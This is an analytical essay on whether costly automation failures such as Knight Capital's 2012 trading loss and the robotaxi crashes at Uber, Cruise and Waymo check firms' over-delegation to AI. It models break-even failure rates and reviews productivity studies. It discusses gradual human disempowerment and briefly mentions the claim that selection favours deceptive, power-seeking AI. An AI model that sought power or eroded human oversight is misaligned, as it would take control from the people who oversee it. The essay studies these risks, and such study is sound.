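# Catastrophic automation failures as a check on over-delegation to AI

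## Why competition might reward or punish handing control to machines

Delegation here means letting an automated system decide and act without a person approving each action. The practice is older than modern AI. Trading firms let software send orders to exchanges, and retailers let algorithms pick which products a shopper sees. Delegation is also growing. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe how the companies that build the most advanced AI models are passing their research and development to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. This work includes safety assessments and decisions about deployment.

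Human oversight is a person's practical ability to review, stop or reverse what an automated system does. A firm with competitors has a reason to cut oversight, because it costs money and slows the firm down, but also a reason to keep it, because it catches mistakes. Writers on AI risk disagree about which reason is stronger across a whole market and over many years. Some expect competition to remove people from decisions that matter to everyone, while others expect it to ruin the firms that try to remove them.

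### The competitive-displacement argument

The pessimistic view is the competitive-displacement argument: firms that keep humans in control lose to firms that do not, so control passes to AI. Two papers give it most of its present shape, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Put together, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

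1. AI systems become cheaper and faster than people, and better at a growing range of tasks, including decisions about investment and supply chains.
2. Firms put the systems to work under supervision, with staff checking what comes out.
3. Months or years pass in which the checks turn up nothing. Checking costs money, so firms stop doing it.
4. Firms widen the assignment. An AI that has written good advertisements to order gets the whole marketing campaign, and later a bank account and the power to hire and fire.
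5. Firms that refuse have higher costs and slower decisions. They lose ground to the others, perhaps to the point of going under.
6. Control over much of the economy ends up with machines, although nobody decided that it should.

Hendrycks compares a firm that refuses to hand control to AI with a clothing company that insists on manual looms. He also argues that selection will favour AI systems that deceive and seek power, but the argument that firms which refuse will be displaced requires only that rival firms compete on cost.

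Kulveit and colleagues add pressures that have little to do with how well an AI makes decisions. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, so investors prefer businesses built on AI. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. Firms stop training people for work they expect to automate, so the supply of skilled workers starts to shrink before the machines arrive. Pistillo and colleagues describe a late stage of the same process, in which the few tasks people still do become bottlenecks and competition pushes companies to hand those to AI as well.

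Step 3 is the weak point. A system with a 2 percent chance each year of causing a disastrous loss has about a 90 percent chance (0.98⁵) of running for five years without one. A perfectly safe system would also run for five years without one, so a manager who sees five quiet years has learned very little about which of the two she owns. The loom comparison hides this because a jammed loom spoils some cloth but does not bankrupt the mill. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, makes the related complaint that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A string of expensive failures would interrupt that progress.

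The argument holds even if managers see the danger. Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders put the chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons at 10 percent, and the chance of defeat without them at 100 percent. They might reasonably take the gamble. A firm that expects to lose its market unless it delegates to AI is in a similar position.

### The reply from disaster

The opposing view is that firms that delegate recklessly tend to drive themselves out of the market and lose their customers to cautious ones. A firm that removes oversight gains speed and saves wages, but it accepts tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. A big enough loss brings ruin, meaning the firm cannot recover as an independent business. The standard example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

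The idea that markets punish unsafe products predates the current debate about AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) drew on the economics of product safety, where scholars generally accept that unsafe products damage a company's reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation. The paper conceded that these forces may produce too little safety. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea to delegation. They expect a constant temptation to let AI handle large tasks from end to end, but they expect the resulting accidents to act as a "natural check" because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes part of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It does not believe that safety concerns will hold back the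 spread of advanced AI for long.

A formula from *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) helps to locate the danger:

$$E[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

Here $F$ is a failure of the system, $H$ is harm, $S$ is how severe the harm is, and $A$ is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. Dropping oversight doesn't change the first factor, how often the system fails, but it raises the middle factor, the chance that a failure causes harm before anybody stops it. So a firm can buy a more reliable system and still end up worse off. Suppose a system fails on one day in 1,000 and staff catch 95 percent of the failures. If the firm replaces it with a system that fails on one day in 5,000 and nobody watches, harmful failures become four times as common, even though failures overall are five times rarer.

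Delegating decisions to AI is not in itself a mistake, though some critics think *Gradual Disempowerment* treats it as one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to an AI that reliably does what people want could itself be a grave error. The useful concept is over-delegation, which means delegating beyond the point at which the expected losses from failure exceed the gains. Whether a firm has over-delegated depends on whether we count only its own losses and gains or society's. Suppose a firm saves $5 million a year by dismissing its reviewers, but takes on a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that would cost it $300 million. Its expected loss is $3 million a year, so the change is profitable. If the same accident would also cost outsiders $400 million, the total expected loss is $7 million a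 year. That exceeds the $5 million saved, so the firm has over-delegated from society's point of view even though it still profits.

Even a firm that wants to avoid over-delegating to AI will find it hard to tell how much is too much. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds penalties for unreliability, legal trouble and damaged reputation to the price of an AI system, and derives a buffer zone in which the AI is cheaper before those penalties but replacing the person saves nothing. The right amount of delegation also changes over time in the model in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026). One incident can trigger others, so the best policy switches between full delegation and shared control as incidents accumulate.

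Oversight can also decay without anyone cutting it, so a firm can end up delegating control to AI even if its organisation chart still shows people in charge. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that as AI grows more reliable, firms may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to watch it. The people overseeing AI also lose skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years, writes none, and may no longer notice what a contract leaves out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the resulting staff, who step in only for emergencies and remain accountable for the outcome but lack the practice to deal with them.

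### What selection needs in order to favour caution

The argument that disasters will check over-delegation relies on selection, a change in the mix of practices in a market because some firms grow and others shrink or die. Armen Alchian (1950) gave the classic account in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. In his example, thousands of drivers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Eventually, only the cars on that road are still moving. In the same way, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. This is encouraging when applied to delegation, because caution could spread through an industry even if no manager in it understood tail risk.

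Selection works only under certain conditions. Hendrycks takes three from the biologist Richard Lewontin and applies them to AI systems: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions become somewhat more specific when applied to firms and their oversight practices.

Competition can reward caution only if firms differ in how much oversight they keep, and still differ when the failures come. Alchian stresses that a firm needs only to beat its actual competitors, so if all of them have dropped oversight, there is no cautious firm for the market to reward. The same is true if reckless firms can drive out cautious ones within five years and the disaster comes in year twelve.

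The loss must also fall on the firm that took the risk. Companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it. If a firm saves on wages by automating while others bear the harm from its accidents, it will grow, and competition will spread the practice instead of removing it.

Frequency is probably the hardest condition to meet. If ten firms each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of ruin through automation, on average one fails per decade, and there is a 37 percent chance that none does. The wage savings come in every month. Alchian argued that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than the careful. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* summarises a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck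 persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Under those conditions, outstanding results come to reflect luck more than skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. A company that dropped its reviewers and has so far avoided disaster would be hard to tell apart from a well-run one.

Finally, competition can favour cautious practices only if those practices last. In a 1982 book, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described the evolution of firms in terms of variation, replication and selection, and Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) develop that approach around habits and routines. If a cautious firm survives a rival's collapse, doubles in size and then dismisses its own reviewers, the collapse has not preserved human review. Such a failure is quite likely when overseers lose skill, since a firm can keep human review as a formal routine after its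 reviewers are no longer competent to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process of this kind in culture rather than in markets. Historically, practices that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to vanish when those communities failed in competition with others. Kulveit and colleagues call this an imperfect guardrail, and they think it weakens once a practice no longer needs people to carry it on. The parallel for firms is fairly close, in that competition eliminates reckless delegation only if the firms that practice it fail.

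### Firms that die and firms that learn

A disaster can change an industry by bankrupting firms or by leading the survivors to change what they do. Alchian distinguished between these processes. The market can "adopt" firms that happen to suit it, or firms can adapt. Learning could be much faster, because a single collapse might change the policy of a hundred competitors within weeks, without further bankruptcies.

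But learning requires more of people than selection does. Alchian notes that trial and error can lead to the best policy only if people can classify each trial as a success or a failure, and removing oversight looks like a success every year until it causes a failure. He also expects firms to copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common. Those firms are still in business, so observers see the companies that cut oversight and prospered, but rarely the ones that cut it and went out of business.

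Neither process necessarily leads to the right amount of delegation. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that natural selection among businesses lets economists treat firms as if they maximised their returns. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* contrasts this with Alchian's milder claim that selection favours only firms that do better than their rivals. Alchian's claim seems the safer one here, and it implies that competition might make an industry somewhat less reckless but still leave it delegating far too much.

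### Punishing recklessness and preserving human control

Markets could punish reckless delegation without keeping humans in control. Suppose that every firm that automated carelessly went bankrupt. The survivors could be firms that kept people in charge, but they could equally be firms that automated everything and tested it well.

Some writers argue that markets do punish recklessness, and that competition can even raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds this in a model where the firms that use AI bear the costs of its failures, and so will pay a provider more for a safer system. The firms in the model are all alike, however, and none drives another out of the market. A second view is that the gains from delegating outweigh the losses. Hendrycks, for example, grants that there are economic incentives for safety but thinks the demand for performance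 overwhelms them. A third view is that firms do learn from failures, but that the lesson they take is how to build better automation. A fourth is that selection among firms cannot protect society, however well it disciplines the firms. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a version of this when they say that a company with a poor attitude to accidents might be so large that it would take much of civilisation down with it before it went bankrupt.

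## The case that markets punish reckless automation

Markets discipline careless automation best when the careless firm loses money quickly and bears most of the losses itself, as Knight Capital did in August 2012. In less than a week, it went from handling about a tenth of American share trading to selling most of itself to a group of rescuers. One of the safeguards it lacked would have taken little more than a technician's time. The robotaxi industry is a slower example, where two aggressive companies dropped out while a more careful one grew.

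### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight was a market maker. It stood ready to buy shares from anyone selling and sell them to anyone buying, and it earned the small gap between the two prices. Software did most of this work. The fullest account of the accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

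The fault lay in SMARS, a program that routed customers' orders to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS took this as a "parent" order and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought all 1,000. An old feature of SMARS called Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. The accident took nine years to build up:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where an order carrying the right marker, or flag, could still switch it on.
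2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have sent child orders without stopping if anything had activated it.
3. In July 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new trading programme for small investors. Knight wrote code to take part, intending it to replace Power Peg, and reused the old flag to switch the new code on.
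4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers. A technician missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
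6. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg.

Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

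Knight employed people to oversee its trading, but they had almost no practical ability to stop it. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen showed positions but not limits. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident, so its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while SMARS kept trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which let orders trigger the old Power Peg code there too.

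The firm had also received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send out erroneous orders. Believers in market discipline can fairly say that Knight ignored the warning and then suffered a loss sixty times larger.

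Despite the fame of the case, it is not fully settled whether Knight was reckless or mostly unlucky. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Varma argues that Knight's biggest mistake was moving the counter in 2005 without retesting. He considers the lack of a second technician perhaps the least serious of three lapses. He also doubts some of the SEC's charges, such as the complaint that SMARS lacked its own controls against erroneous orders, because code that receives instructions only from other code would not normally repeat the checks.

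The defect sat in Knight's software for seven years without harming the firm commercially, then nearly destroyed it in one morning. If Knight's rivals had similar leftover code on their own servers, the market punished Knight for bad luck at least as much as for bad practice. The SEC's order covers only Knight, so it does not show how far the firm had fallen below its competitors' standards.

### The bill

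Knight's shares fell 75 percent, from a close of $10.33 on the day before the accident to $2.58 on the day after it, according to the Washington Examiner's *News Summary* (2012). Rexrode (2012) reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* that at least two financial institutions had also stopped trading with the firm, at least temporarily.

The customers' reaction was probably the more dangerous one. Knight relied on short-term funding, some of it renewed daily. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that the loss had made customers and trading partners lose confidence in it and had caused a liquidity crisis that threatened its survival. A firm in this position can fail within days even if its assets exceed its debts. The trading loss itself was roughly two and a half times the $187 million Knight earned before tax in 2011.

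Knight Capital Group's *Form 8-K* (2012) sets out the terms of the company's rescue on 6 August. Six investors, including the investment bank Jefferies, the private equity firm Blackstone and the rival market maker Getco, paid $400 million for preferred stock with a 2 percent dividend. They could convert it into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, which would give them about 73 percent of the company. Stock exchange rules would normally have required a shareholder vote, but Knight used an exception for companies whose financial viability is in danger. Its existing shareholders therefore had no vote on a deal that would leave them with about 27 percent of the company.

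Knight had some choice of rescuer. It turned down a $500 million loan offer from Citadel, a direct competitor, according to an American Bankruptcy Institute notice summarising a Bloomberg report. Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* reports that two large brokerages quickly resumed sending orders after the rescue. Such rescues complicate the question of who pays for a failure, but this one did not spare Knight's shareholders.

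In December 2012, Knight agreed to merge with Getco. The deal offered shareholders $3.75 in cash or one share in the combined company for each Knight share, which valued Knight at about $1.4 billion (Knight Capital Group and GETCO, 2012). At $3.75, shareholders who had held on since the day before the accident recovered 36% of what their shares had been worth that day. The investors who rescued Knight had bought in at $1.50 a share, so they had more than doubled their money on paper.

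The deal closed in July 2013 and created KCG Holdings, with Getco's chief executive in charge. Knight's chief executive left within days, and elEconomista put his 2013 pay at $7.9 million. Four years later the trading firm Virtu bought KCG for $20 a share, again about $1.4 billion (Virtu Financial, 2017). The share count had changed, so the $20 price is not comparable with the earlier $3.75. Knight never recovered as an independent business, so the accident counts as having ruined the company.

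Knight's trading loss was 38 times the $12 million penalty it paid in October 2013 to settle with the SEC. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges. Knight's trades also helped to move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5 percent, so some outside investors got worse prices and others got better ones. Still, Knight and its shareholders bore most of the damage, which is necessary for market selection to favour caution.

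Customers seem to have forgiven Knight faster than investors did. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* for 2012 shows revenue down only 5 percent in its electronic execution business, which earns commissions for handling clients' trades, and down 8 percent in institutional sales. Seven months of that year came before the accident, so the annual figures understate the damage. Even so, they suggest that clients did not leave for good. The risk of losing customers was acute for a few days, then eased once Knight had money again.

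### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Knight's loss took less than an hour, but punishment in the robotaxi industry took years, and much more of it came from regulators.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California took Cruise's cars off the road, and the company recalled them. Fortune (2024) reported a further recall of 1,200 Cruise cars in August 2024 over hard braking. General Motors then gave up on the robotaxi business.

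An internal review followed the San Francisco accident, and Scientific American described Cruise as having put speed of development and expansion ahead of safety. Unlike the other leading robotaxi companies, Cruise had no chief safety officer and no effective safety management system. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expanded during the same period. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

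Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on a comparison of four self-driving car companies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe Waymo's approach to safety as conservative and open, Cruise's and Tesla's as aggressive, and that of Uber's unit as notoriously lax. "Market success has been strongly correlated with safety," they write, and they think the correlation is causal. They argue that Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence, and that poor safety also contributed to Uber's failure.

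The argument that firms lose because they are less safe is convincing for Cruise, but the evidence is thinner for the industry as a whole. Four companies are a very small sample. Waymo also had a long head start and a rich parent company that could absorb years of losses, which made it easier to be patient about safety. Observers judged Uber's and Cruise's safety cultures after their accidents, when any company would have looked worse. Tesla doesn't yet fit the pattern either. Narayanan and Kapoor left its fate open, and Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* notes that it has since launched robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas.

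Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", which seems too modest given that they attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence, a penalty imposed by regulators rather than the market. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* takes the opposite view, arguing that without sufficient regulation and clear standards, self-driving companies will cut corners to reach the market sooner.

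The two positions are closer than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often raced to the bottom on safety, including in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. They argue that this happens when firms can push the cost of accidents onto others, and stops when regulation makes the firms pay. They also think market discipline depends on people being able to trace a harm to a product, which is fairly easy after a car crash but very hard with a social media feed. They concede that market forces arguably failed to align social media companies' revenues with the public interest.

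### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo, the leader, isn't exempt. In early November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction-site incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

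Waymo then went further than the order required and stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second freeway halt of the year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026), but its cars kept running on city streets.

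This can support the market-discipline view. Nobody had been hurt in the construction closure, yet Waymo lost access to a valuable part of its business within a week and chose to extend the pause to states that had not asked for one. A company that has a reputation to protect and has seen what happened to Cruise has good reason to act this way.

But the penalty bore little relation to the overall harm that Waymo's cars cause. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune also reported, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Noema's essay adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. Regulators and the public respond to incidents they can see, especially strange ones on video, and a low injury rate is much harder to see. This kind of pressure gets a company to fix how its cars handle construction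 zones, but it is a poor guide to whether the company has delegated too much or too little.

The risk of failure can also push companies to delegate too little to AI. Semafor attributes Google's slow rollout of driverless cars to its awareness of that risk, and cites a 2017 report from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND's researchers found that releasing cars that drive only a little better than people could save hundreds of thousands more lives over three decades than waiting for much better ones.

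### Putting a price on failure

A firm doesn't have to suffer a disaster to be disciplined by the prospect of one, provided that it counts the risk as a cost. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* works out what such a firm would do. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a firm moves a task from a person to an AI system only if

$$C_{AI} + \lambda R_{AI} < C_{H} + \lambda R_{H}$$

where $C$ is the direct cost of having the AI or the human do the task, $R$ is the risk that comes with it, and $\lambda$ measures how much the firm cares about risk. Firms can weight the parts of the AI's risk differently: a hospital might care most about legal exposure, and a consumer brand about its reputation.

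A firm might pay a person $100 to check a contract, with mistakes costing an average of $5 per contract. An AI system would do the check for $10, but once in 10,000 contracts it makes an error costing $1 million, which adds an average of $100 per contract. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the human costs $105 and the AI $110, so the human keeps the job even though the AI's direct cost is a tenth as high. The same firm might use AI to write routine emails, where a mistake costs almost nothing. It ends up using both people and AI without a law requiring it.

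This is the market-discipline view in its simplest form, but the mix of human and AI work is less stable than it looks. In the model, whichever worker is cheaper after accounting for risk gets all of a given task. If a better AI makes the million-dollar error only once in 20,000 contracts, its cost per contract, including risk, drops to $60, and the human loses every contract. The paper also proves that a task that has gone to AI in this way does not come back if human costs stay fixed, AI costs (including risk) never rise, and switching costs are negligible. If a law requires some minimum share of human work while AI is cheaper, the firm keeps exactly that minimum. The risk of failure therefore protects human work only while it keeps the AI's total cost above the human's.

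The model also takes the risk figures as given, but a firm has to estimate them. When Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls in 2011, they did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A firm like that would enter a risk near zero, so automation would look worthwhile under the formula, and the prospect of punishment would not restrain managers who did not foresee it.

### Who took over

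Knight and Cruise both suffered for poor safeguards, but neither lost its place to a firm that kept people in charge of each decision. Bloomberg News' *Knight Capital Ducks Insolvency With $400 Million Investment* described Getco, which helped rescue Knight and then merged with it, as an automated trading firm. Reuters' *High-Speed Trading Firm Virtu Financial Is Buying Rival KCG* (2017) described Virtu, which later bought the merged company, as a high-speed trading firm. According to Knight's own annual report for 2012, published after the accident, automated models still carried out the "vast majority" of its market making.

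It is also not obvious that Knight's business passed to a firm that managed its automation better. In *Some Things We Learned From The GETCO 8-K*, Themis Trading (2013) pointed out that Getco's share of American stock trading fell from about 19 percent in 2009 to about 3 percent by mid-2013. Knight and Getco presented their merger as a way to combine Knight's customers with Getco's technology and capital. Getco may well have had better controls than Knight, but its ability to raise money at the right moment is enough to explain why it took over.

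The robotaxi comparison gives even less support to the hope that markets will preserve human control. Waymo leads the industry with nobody at the wheel, while Uber, which had a person at the wheel in Tempe, no longer has a self-driving unit. Both cases are consistent with the competitive-displacement argument, because control passed to machines in both industries anyway.

A narrower kind of human control works better. According to Paoletto, Waymo enters new areas through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads, so people decide where the cars may drive even though they no longer drive them. At Knight, nobody could have approved millions of orders in 45 minutes, but a second technician could easily have checked eight servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the accident. Such checks cost firms little because they happen once per release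 instead of once per order, so competition puts much less pressure on firms to drop them. But humans will not necessarily keep making these checks. Pistillo and colleagues describe AI companies handing work to AI agents, including decisions about deployment.

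## The case that the gains from delegation outweigh the failures

Poor safeguards seriously harmed Knight Capital and Cruise. People who expect delegation to prevail can accept this because their argument is about averages. If firms that delegate grow fast enough, the survivors' gains more than offset the losses from firms that collapse, and delegation spreads through an industry even if it destroys a firm every few years.

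### The break-even failure rate

Suppose an industry has many firms that delegate and many that keep people in charge. In a year without disaster, a delegating firm grows by a fraction $g$ more than a cautious one. Each delegating firm also has a yearly chance $p$ of ruin through automation, independent of the others. Over a year the delegating group loses a fraction $p$ of its members while the rest pull ahead by $g$, so its size relative to the cautious group changes by a factor of $(1+g)(1-p)$. Its market share rises as long as

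$$(1+g)(1-p) > 1, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{g}{1+g}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate, the yearly chance of failure at which expected losses cancel the growth advantage. The break-even rate is about 2.0 percent for a growth advantage of 2 percent, 4.8 percent for an advantage of 5 percent, and 16.7 percent for an advantage of 20 percent.

Delegating firms can hold their share as a group even if most of them fail. With a 5 percent annual growth advantage and a 4.8 percent annual chance of ruin, only 38 of every 100 remain after 20 years. Each survivor has by then grown to about 2.65 times the size of a comparable cautious firm, so the group keeps its original share.

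Most failures destroy only part of a firm. If a failure wipes out a fraction $L$ of it, the break-even rate rises to $g/((1+g)L)$:

| Growth advantage | Failure destroys the whole firm | Half of it | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 2.0% | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| 5% a year | 4.8% | 9.5% | 47.6% |
| 20% a year | 16.7% | 33.3% | no limit |

In the last cell, a firm could have a failure every year and still gain on its rivals. Knight's shareholders recovered 36 percent of their money in the merger, so their $L$ was 0.64. With a 5 percent growth advantage, delegating firms could each take a loss that size about every 13 years without losing share as a group.

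The sum assumes that firms fail independently, which is probably its weakest assumption. A common-mode failure, in which one fault hits many firms because they share a system, supplier or model, could remove most of the delegating group in a single year. The sum also holds $p$ and $g$ constant, but $p$ may rise as reviewers lose their skills, and $g$ may shrink as rivals copy whatever works. Cautious firms have accidents too, so $p$ should count only the extra risk that comes from delegating. In an industry with few firms, chance can outweigh the average effect. The sum also omits harm to outsiders, so a practice can pass this test easily while costing society more than it earns.

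### How much firms gain from AI

Recent estimates of the yearly gain for ordinary firms range from roughly 0.5 to 2 percent. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measured AI investment by how many people with AI skills a firm employs. More investment went with faster productivity growth in recent years, though not over the previous decade. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) reports the effect as an extra 6.2 percentage points of growth in sales per worker over the six years to 2024, or about one point a year, for firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster.

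Executives give similar figures. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 finance executives how AI had changed their companies' revenue and headcount. Their answers implied that AI raised productivity by 0.6 percent in 2025, and they expected 1.8 percent in 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or jobs over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year.

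A firm can become more productive without growing, since it can keep its savings as profit instead of cutting prices to win customers. But if we treat productivity gains as growth for a rough estimate, these figures give break-even rates between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent, so delegation would stop spreading if it ruined between one firm in 220 and one in 57 each year. That is a high rate for failures that are supposed to be rare, although it is far below the 16.7 percent break-even rate for very fast growth.

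Several studies find even less:

- *Ireland.* *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* followed Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and found average gains that were small, slow to arrive and short-lived.
- *Large American companies.* In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), deeper adoption did not consistently go with higher revenue per employee.
- *The American economy.* Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge the effect on overall productivity growth to be small so far.
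- *American factories.* McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that productivity fell at first. Early adopters later grew faster, provided they survived the dip.

The factory result matters for the sum because some adopters may go out of business during the dip without having any accident. A study of the survivors gives a fair estimate of $g$ but misses part of $p$.

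At the other extreme, *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that small sellers on a Chinese shopping platform raised their monthly sales by 51.6 percent after adopting its AI tools. The tools mostly expanded the market instead of taking sales from sellers who didn't use them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments at an online retailer, where the results ranged from no detectable effect to a 16.3 percent rise in sales, depending on how the AI was used. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment on 515 startups, firms that learned how others had reorganised around AI earned 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. A few big winners like these can drive selection even when the typical adopter gains little.

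Many of these gains may also happen only once. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, compared European firms with similar American ones and estimated that AI raised the level of labour productivity by 4 percent. If delegation adds a 1 percent yearly chance of ruin, the group's advantage from a single 4 percent gain is gone in about four years, and if it adds 0.1 percent, in about 39. The Chinese sellers' 51.6 percent gain would last about 41 years against the 1 percent risk. The pessimists' argument holds over decades only if AI keeps improving in ways that cautious firms cannot match, or if the risk is very small.

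### What dropping oversight would add

A firm can adopt AI and keep its reviewers, so cautious firms can also get most of the gains above. The $g$ that matters for over-delegation is the extra growth a firm gets by removing its reviewers, and none of these studies measures it.

The closest evidence comes from software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms as they took up AI coding tools. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' output of finished software rose by less. With AI agents, this was because code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it is added to the codebase, took longer and drew more comments.

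A firm that stopped reviewing would collect the missing output at once, but some of it would be faulty code. Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision, so the reviewers were slower partly because they had more to fix. The faulty code would reduce the firm's net gain and weaken its incentive to stop reviewing, though the gain could still be positive.

Current figures may also understate the future gains from delegation. Baslandze and colleagues ran their surveys near the end of 2025, when AI use was still light. The median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. A firm that hands whole departments to AI agents could gain much more than one with a few subscriptions. If that advantage reached 20 percent a year, only very frequent disasters could stop delegation from spreading.

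### Fault, spread and harm

The failure rate $p$ combines several factors that a firm can change separately. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* gives a formula that keeps them separate, multiplying the chance of a fault by the chance that it causes harm and by the severity of the harm. The formula relies on the assumptions that harm never occurs without a fault and that the level of automation does not affect how often faults occur.

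The paper scores automation from 0 to 1 on three scales: how much the system decides alone, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they notice a fault. The overall level is the highest of the three scores. Knight would score near the top however much formal authority its staff had, because they couldn't stop the trading in time.

In one worked example, a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The system makes an error in 3 percent of them, and each error that goes uncaught costs $50,000 on average.

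| | High automation | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Faults a month | 30 | 30 |
| Share that cause harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful incidents a month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected monthly loss | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

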